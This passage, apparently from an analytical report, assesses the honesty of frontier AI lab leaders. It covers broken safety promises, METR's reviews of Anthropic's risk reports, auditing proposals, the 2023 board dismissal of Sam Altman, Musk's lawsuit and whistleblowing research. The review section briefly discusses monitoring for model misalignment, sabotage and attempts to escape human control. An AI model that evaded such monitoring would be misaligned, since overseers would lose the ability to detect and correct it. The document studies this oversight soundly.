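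### Four promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to superalignment, its project for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the superalignment team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would integrate the work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

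If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke this promise. Because the promise covered four years, the company could have supplied most of the computing power later, but it disbanded the team after ten months. Records of how OpenAI allocated its chips would show how much the team received. To show that the promise was a lie, an assessor would also need evidence that OpenAI's leaders never meant to keep it.

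Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic said then that the policy required it to pause training temporarily if its safety procedures could not keep up. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it.

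Anthropic announced this change of mind and gave its reasons. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop has little value if it lapses whenever rivals keep going. An assessor could reasonably ask Amodei and Kaplan what they expected to happen when they made the promise, and compare their answers with any internal documents from that time.

In July 2023, Google and other developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering topics such as safety evaluations. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a report. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had tested the model's safety internally. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release. When British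 parliamentarians later accused it of breaking similar commitments made at a summit in Seoul, Google said it was fulfilling them.

Google kept the promise late if "public releases" has its ordinary meaning, but Google took the term to exclude experimental releases. The public record doesn't show whether Hassabis, Pichai or somebody more junior decided to release the model before the report was ready.

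xAI was one of 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, before a summit in Paris the following February. It published a draft that month, which applied only to future models, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that date in May without any public explanation and published the framework in August. A published draft is partial performance at best, and the finished policy was about six months late. Musk's own part in the delay is unknown.

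Assessors can score these promises because each includes a number, a date or a specific event. Most safety promises are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Some commitments had weakened over time, and without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. An assessor should therefore save every version and score a company against the one in force at the time.

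The law may make this problem worse, because a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine than one that makes vague ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for creating a second "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this on grounds of flexibility too.

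### Lists compiled by critics

*The OpenAI Files*, published in June 2025, is the best-known attempt to compile one company's record. Nolan (2025) reports in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled it from legal complaints, news reports, open letters and social media posts. Most of the material was already public, and much of it concerns Altman. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

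The compilers set out to document concerns, and nobody compiled the promises OpenAI and Altman kept, so a reader cannot use the length of the list to estimate how often either behaves badly. Ten articles based on the same unnamed source count as one piece of evidence. A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, which remain untested until a court examines them.

All five former colleagues whom Nolan names as critics of Altman or OpenAI later founded or joined competing companies, so they have an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation. But people who had lost confidence in a leader would likely leave and work elsewhere, and some of the five raised their concerns while still at OpenAI. Their motives make it more important to check their claims but don't justify dismissing them.

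*The OpenAI Files* is most useful as an index. An assessor can trace each item to its original source, find OpenAI's reply, decide whether the item concerns a lie, a broken promise, a change of mind or an error, and then search just as hard for items in the company's favour. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical website, contains one such item. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to appoint one more director to its Foundation who did not also sit on the board of the business, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but suggests that the timing was a public relations move. The appointment still counts as a kept promise for scoring purposes, whatever OpenAI's motive.

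The dispute between Calvin and Amodei shows that two accurate lists can support opposite conclusions. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed to conflict with its call for the industry to slow down, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei also called some of Calvin's examples ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic had handled others badly. A reader can check every item on both lists and still not know how representative either list is. Solving that problem would require a rule for choosing items, set before anyone looks at the record.

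The same search must also cover every company, because a leader with well-organised critics will have a longer file than one who has attracted less attention, even if their conduct is identical.

### Outside checks on safety claims

The evidence for most safety claims is inside the company. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety measures, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

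They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving out such examples is relevant to candour because it can mislead people even if every published sentence is true, though a company may also have security reasons for not describing its weak points.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more favourable to the company. Its reviewers had seen an unredacted report and other materials, and they found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

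METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for this risk, which is another reason to keep old versions.

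Deeper access came with more secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the information could help other developers move faster. In November a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed, so readers know where they are relying on its word.

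Preparing for an outside check can expose mistakes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth break-in in transcripts that its first search had missed and that staff came across while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such checks routine. Auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff. Companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the companies and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

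The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on information the company supplies, and they could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and say the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, an auditor who finds no deception may not have seen the evidence of it.

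Cotra (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that staff ran a particular test on a particular model, but whether passing it means the model is safe is a matter of judgment, on which an honest leader and an honest auditor may disagree.

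Published ratings cover more companies but rely on less evidence. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the software company Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

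One item in SaferAI's ratings, "tone from the top", covers whether a company's leaders show a clear commitment to managing risk. Raters judge this indirectly, from what companies publish, and a company may not act on its published commitments. A chief executive could therefore improve the score by approving a better statement without changing how the company acts. The item would be more informative if raters could also see what happened the last time a safety team asked for a delay.

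Outside checks can show that a company's claim was wrong or incomplete without showing who was responsible. Many people contribute to a risk report, and a leader may approve it after reading only a summary. To connect the claim to the leader, an auditor would need to know who approved the wording, which warnings that person had received and whether anyone had objected. If a chief executive had read a warning and then approved a statement that concealed it, that would be strong evidence of dishonesty. If nobody had passed the warning on, that would instead suggest that the company was badly run and that its leader had not made sure bad news reached them.

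## How a board investigates its chief executive: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

Outsiders seldom know which warnings a lab leader received before approving a statement. A board can find out by reading internal documents and questioning the people who wrote them. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors concluded that Sam Altman had not been candid with them and dismissed him, but he returned within five days. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal, and in 2026 many of the people involved gave evidence about it in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Outsiders still can't say with confidence whether Altman lied to his board.

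### What a board can do

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's nonprofit and many large American companies, gives each director the right to inspect the corporation's records for purposes related to the job. A board can also interview employees, hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and suspend or dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

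A formal inquiry usually has five steps:

1. The board gives a committee of directors with no stake in the outcome the authority to investigate.
2. The committee hires a law firm, which reports to it and not to the chief executive.
3. The company orders staff to keep all relevant messages and files.
4. The lawyers read the documents and interview witnesses, often leaving the chief executive until late, when they have evidence to ask about.
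5. They report to the committee, orally or in writing, and the board decides what to do.

American lawyers normally warn the employees they interview that their client is the company, which may later disclose what an employee said. An employee who expects the chief executive to keep the job therefore has a reason to be careful about what they say.

Boards like to use law firms partly because attorney-client privilege lets a company keep communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained this in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), and said that publishing an investigation's findings is generally not in a company's interest. Privilege makes it safer for directors to ask for bad news, but it also allows them to withhold it.

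A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, without proving that they lied. It can also keep one it distrusts because the alternatives look worse. So an outsider can't infer much about a leader's honesty from the board's decision alone.

### The evidence against Altman

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, first took her complaints directly to Altman. In a private September 2022 memo, reported by The Standard, she told him that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", a criticism of his management rather than his honesty.

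Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and a director. He considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board voted, and discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the partial *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

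After several directors left during 2023, the board consisted of Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever took his concerns to the three independents, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote another memo criticising Brockman.

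Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

The directors had complaints of their own. McCauley testified that they worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about concerns that senior executives had raised. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes an interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

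OpenAI's later directors replied that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why Altman did not think the release important enough to mention, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs checking against board papers and messages from late 2022, which should show what the directors knew.

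Toner said that Altman had an innocuous explanation for every incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents. Several incidents together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. Suppose a board knows of five incidents, each with a 70% chance of an innocent explanation. If they are independent, the chance that all five are innocent is about 17% (0.7⁵). But the directors' judgments of the incidents may not be independent, because directors who have become suspicious will interpret the next one less generously. A chief executive also has thousands of conversations a year, and picking out the worst five could make most people look dishonest.

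### What was wrong with the memo

Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots, and much of his other information, from Murati. The memo alleged, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap, and Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him.

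Sutskever also didn't speak to several employees whom his memo named as witnesses. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him to do so and that he had fully believed Murati. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of these employees, but did not know whether they had. Much of the long memo therefore relied on one person. Screenshots are better evidence than memories because they preserve the exact words, but whoever selects them can leave out messages that would change their meaning. Sutskever told the lawyers he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

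The memo also mixed dishonesty with other faults. In one episode that Sutskever described as lying, Altman told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was dishonest if Altman meant either of them to believe something false, but it was poor management if he had changed his mind or was avoiding an argument. Sutskever also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions that Dario Amodei had set while working at OpenAI. That would be indecision, which has no bearing on whether Altman told the truth.

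### The dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving after "a deliberative review process", because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no example. Murati would be interim chief executive while the board searched for a permanent one. Brockman, who was to lose his position as chairman but stay at the company, resigned the same day.

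Staff and investors had no way to judge whether the directors were right. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed them for a fuller justification. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Fortune (2023) reported that she soon moved to rehire him. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

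Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered him and Brockman jobs. Sutskever also signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified he did so to try to save the company from destruction. Signing therefore showed that he thought the dismissal had gone badly wrong, but it was not a retraction of what he had written about Altman.

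Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. He opposed the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Sutskever also recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its mission and might in principle have to sacrifice the business for it, but employees with valuable shares were unlikely to accept that from a board that would not explain its decision.

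On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. He later testified that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she had worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

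### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of the dismissal, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that:

- The dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman.
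- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its decision and reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.
- The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
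- They had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board then declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It appointed three more directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous reporting line for staff.

The summary does not state whether Altman misled the board. WilmerHale could have found that his conduct did not "mandate removal" because he had told no lies, or because it did not consider his lies serious enough. The endorsement of the old board's account of its reasons confirms only that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he lacked candour, not that he actually did. The finding about process is much clearer, and it is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" that the directors had announced.

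O'Brien and Hadero reported at the time that OpenAI had not released the full report, but a written report may never have existed. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman which, according to Tech Brew, found that the review had never produced one. OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times. Without a written report, directors who joined later would have had to rely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers told them, and nobody could now compare the published summary with the original findings.

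OpenAI had ordinary reasons for secrecy. Musk had first sued the company a week before the review ended, and witnesses may have spoken on the understanding that their words would stay private. But a company can protect witnesses and still publish which allegations the lawyers examined, how Altman responded and whether the documents supported him.

The committee's independence is also open to question. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit would have restarted the crisis they had joined to end. Taylor's company, Sierra, used OpenAI's technology in its products. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law that the review felt "more like a showpiece"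 to restore confidence. He said this less than two weeks after OpenAI announced that it had hired the firm, so he was commenting on the review's purpose rather than the firm's work.

The new directors defended their conclusion in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by the dismissal. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) quotes the new directors as finding Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of almost daily contact with the company. Taylor had also described the board's support for Altman as unanimous. That board included D'Angelo, who had seen Sutskever's memo and voted to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo's support is some evidence in Altman's favour, though he may only have concluded that OpenAI could not do without Altman.

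The *New Yorker* also obtained notes Dario Amodei made while working at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of his and Sutskever's documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival, but he left OpenAI in 2020, so the notes predate that rivalry. That makes them better evidence than anything he might write about Altman today, though they are still one man's view of a colleague he disagreed with.

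### What witnesses told the court

Musk's lawsuit brought out evidence kept private in the review. In July 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about Altman's dismissal (Eslinger, 2025). In October the court made Sutskever produce his memo about Brockman, which the directors had read before they dismissed Altman (MLex, 2025).

The WilmerHale review played almost no part in the trial. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. She ruled that OpenAI could not use the review to strengthen its case because that would require a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". Her reasoning is also useful outside court, where a conclusion deserves little weight from people who cannot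 examine how the investigators reached it.

Toner told the court by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, not on a single incident. Murati, also by video, answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman honest by the autumn of 2023. She said he told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

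Murati alleged that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to a report in The Verge relayed by Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati said no.

Sutskever's memo contained what appears to be the same allegation, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo and the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. The memo doesn't corroborate Murati, because Sutskever got the story from her. He had not asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Kwon's evidence and the safety board's records could establish what the lawyers advised and whether the board reviewed the model. If the lawyers had never cleared it, an assessor would still have to ask whether Altman had misunderstood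 them.

WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from safety concerns is compatible with Murati's account. A director could be confident that GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and still object to a chief executive misstating legal advice about it. Musk's lawyers asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he gave no opinion on whether it had happened.

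Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Achiam and Murati may both be right, because a person can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. Achiam may also have been misled without finding out. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy.

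Almost every witness had something to gain or lose. According to Local News Matters, Achiam confirmed that his OpenAI shares were worth more than $10 million. Murati runs her own AI company, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever also founded an AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and its value had risen since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence against Altman is therefore hard to dismiss as self-interest, though his reliance on Murati weakens it.

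### Altman's answers

When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman paused and said, "I think so." DW reports that Molo asked twice whether he had misled people in business. Altman first replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and the second time said, "I do not think so." He said he disagreed with the former colleagues who had called him dishonest. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying.

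Altman's pause is poor evidence of anything. Murati also paused for a long time before saying "Not always", and anyone who treats his hesitation as a sign of guilt should treat hers as a sign of doubt. Molo's broad questions were also unhelpful, since hardly anyone is *completely* trustworthy and a liar can say yes as easily as an honest person.

He asked a better question about Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest he held through another company he had invested in. His statement may have been literally true, but the omission would still be dishonest if he knew the senators would conclude he had no financial interest in OpenAI. To decide that, an assessor would need to know how large the interest was and what Altman had in mind when he answered. Altman said he had fully disclosed the conflicts from his other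 investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, and had withdrawn from decisions where appropriate.

Molo cited eight people, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. Their accounts were not fully independent, because several of them had discussed Altman with one another and one had relied heavily on another's screenshots. OpenAI's lead lawyer called Molo's approach a "character assassination".

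### Musk's credibility and the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers had ruled before the trial that Musk's own credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", because xAI competes with OpenAI. On the stand, Musk acknowledged that he had no contract setting terms for his donations, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports. He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its charter. When questioned about how much he had given, he put it at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

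Altman testified that in 2017 Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit subsidiary as long as he controlled it. Altman said he did not believe Musk's assurance that this control would be temporary. He also said that Musk, when asked what would happen to that control when he died, suggested it might pass to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. If Altman's account is accurate, it casts doubt on Musk's reasons for suing, but Musk's accusations could still be true.

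Some of the evidence about Musk concerned judgment more than honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) describes testimony that he lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development and had a hot temper. Achiam recalled a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk said he was leaving OpenAI's board to pursue advanced AI faster elsewhere. When Achiam told him that a race would be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". About 50 or 60 people attended, so others could confirm or correct the story. The incident is relevant because a leader who insults people for raising safety concerns will probably hear fewer of them. But Achiam has a large stake in OpenAI, so his evidence about Musk needs the same caution as his evidence about Altman.

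On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had filed his claims too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

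The court therefore did not decide whether Altman or Musk was honest. Cai and Seetharaman report that both men's credibility came under repeated attack during 11 days of testimony and arguments. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled that question, because the jury had to consider whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke it and whether they unjustly enriched themselves. A juror could have answered no to all three while believing everything Murati said about Altman.

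### Why the inquiries did not settle the question

Because the directors had kept their evidence secret from Altman, they could have asked him for a full account of the GPT-4 Turbo review before showing him what they had, a police interview technique known as the strategic use of evidence. They dismissed him without asking. Their secrecy also made it risky to approach witnesses, who might have alerted him, so they had neither his explanation nor the evidence that could have confirmed or refuted it.

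The directors also depended on Altman, the person they were judging, for much of their information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The independent directors had other jobs, and Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. When the directors stopped trusting Altman, they turned to executives who had grievances against him. If the safety board had routinely sent its decisions directly to the directors, they could have checked the GPT-4 Turbo story without asking Altman, Murati or Sutskever.

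The board had not prepared a successor. It announced "utmost confidence" in Murati, but she did not support the dismissal and soon worked to reverse it. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, which is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she wanted him to stay. Her view may have changed, or Sutskever may have mistaken her complaints for agreement. The directors needed to know which it was before putting her in charge.

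Finally, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because OpenAI depended on researchers who could resign and on Microsoft's money and computing power. Once most of the staff threatened to leave, the directors had to weigh Altman's honesty against the company's survival, so outsiders can infer very little about his honesty from the decision to take him back. Alphabet's board would be in a stronger position if it doubted Hassabis, because Google has other executives and other sources of income.

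A further difficulty is that Altman is chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees. Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." The Foundation's board can still dismiss him, but it needs information that does not come through him.

### Whether the directors were wrong

The criticism of the directors' methods is largely justified. Sutskever, who voted with them, called the process "rushed" and said the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. The directors could have put Altman on leave, hired a law firm, interviewed the witnesses named in the memo and given him a chance to reply. They could also have published one or two documented examples when they announced their decision. In their defence, every extra step would have made it more likely that Altman would find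 out and organise against them, as Sutskever feared. Lawyers may also have advised against publishing accusations that could lead to a libel suit. But the decision was reversed despite the secrecy, and the lack of published evidence made it much harder for staff to support the directors.

Toner's part in the vote is another weakness. In October 2023 she had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. In March 2024 he apologised for his handling of a dispute with a former board member, presumably Toner, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care", but he did not admit to lying. Toner was judging someone with whom she had a personal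 dispute, and boards use committees of uninvolved directors to avoid this. However, the other three directors who voted with her had reached the same conclusion, and they could check what Altman had told each of them about her by comparing their accounts.

The directors may also have been wrong to remove Altman. Murati said that he was sometimes deceptive but still thought he should stay. A board could reasonably take the same view if the deceptions were minor and the likely replacement worse. That view would be much harder to defend if the deceptions concerned safety reviews, because the directors depended on those reviews to know whether a model was fit to release.

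The later board's good experience of Altman deserves some weight, as does Taylor's evidence that he disclosed his conflicts of interest. But directors can vouch only for what they have been able to check, and Altman had strong reasons to be careful with them after losing his job over his dealings with the previous board. Toner, McCauley and Murati all described firsthand dealings that had led them to distrust him. Their agreement is good evidence that his candour with senior colleagues was a problem. It does not establish that he knowingly told any particular lie, because no one has publicly tested a specific allegation against the documents, the accounts of the other people involved and Altman's own explanation.

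## What staff can see and whether they can report it

A leader's colleagues can notice dishonesty that nobody else can. Suppose a chief executive tells researchers that a safety test needs another month, then tells investors that testing is complete. The investors hear only the second statement, and a director may hear neither. An employee who hears both and knows whether the test has finished can tell which statement is false.

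### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem. In about a third of cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

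Employees exposed 17% of the rest, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because a journalist who got a secret tip from an employee would get the credit.

Even so, 17% is a small share for the group that knows the most. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so most of those who know must stay silent. They may fear for their jobs, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, or about 14 of 17, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or getting a significantly different job. Another ten or so whistleblowers concealed their identities. About five of the named employees sued for wrongful dismissal and may have had a grudge. The researchers could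 not tell whether the companies had punished these employees for speaking or the employees had spoken because they were dismissed.

Money made a difference to whether employees reported fraud. Under American law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries, and weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002, after the Enron scandal, had any effect. They had only a couple of years of data on the new law, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a ban on retaliation.

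Staff at frontier developers have a financial incentive not to report misconduct by their company's leader. Much of their wealth is often in the company's shares, which could lose value if they accuse the leader, and nobody offers a reward for revealing that a chief executive misled the board.

### The petition to bring Altman back

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter by the end of 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman. They threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Taylor, the new chairman, later answered Toner's criticism by saying that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

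The signatories had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, and the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the deal could be in jeopardy if Altman stayed away. After he returned, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though former employees and other investors could sell too. Fortune (2023) carried a report that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

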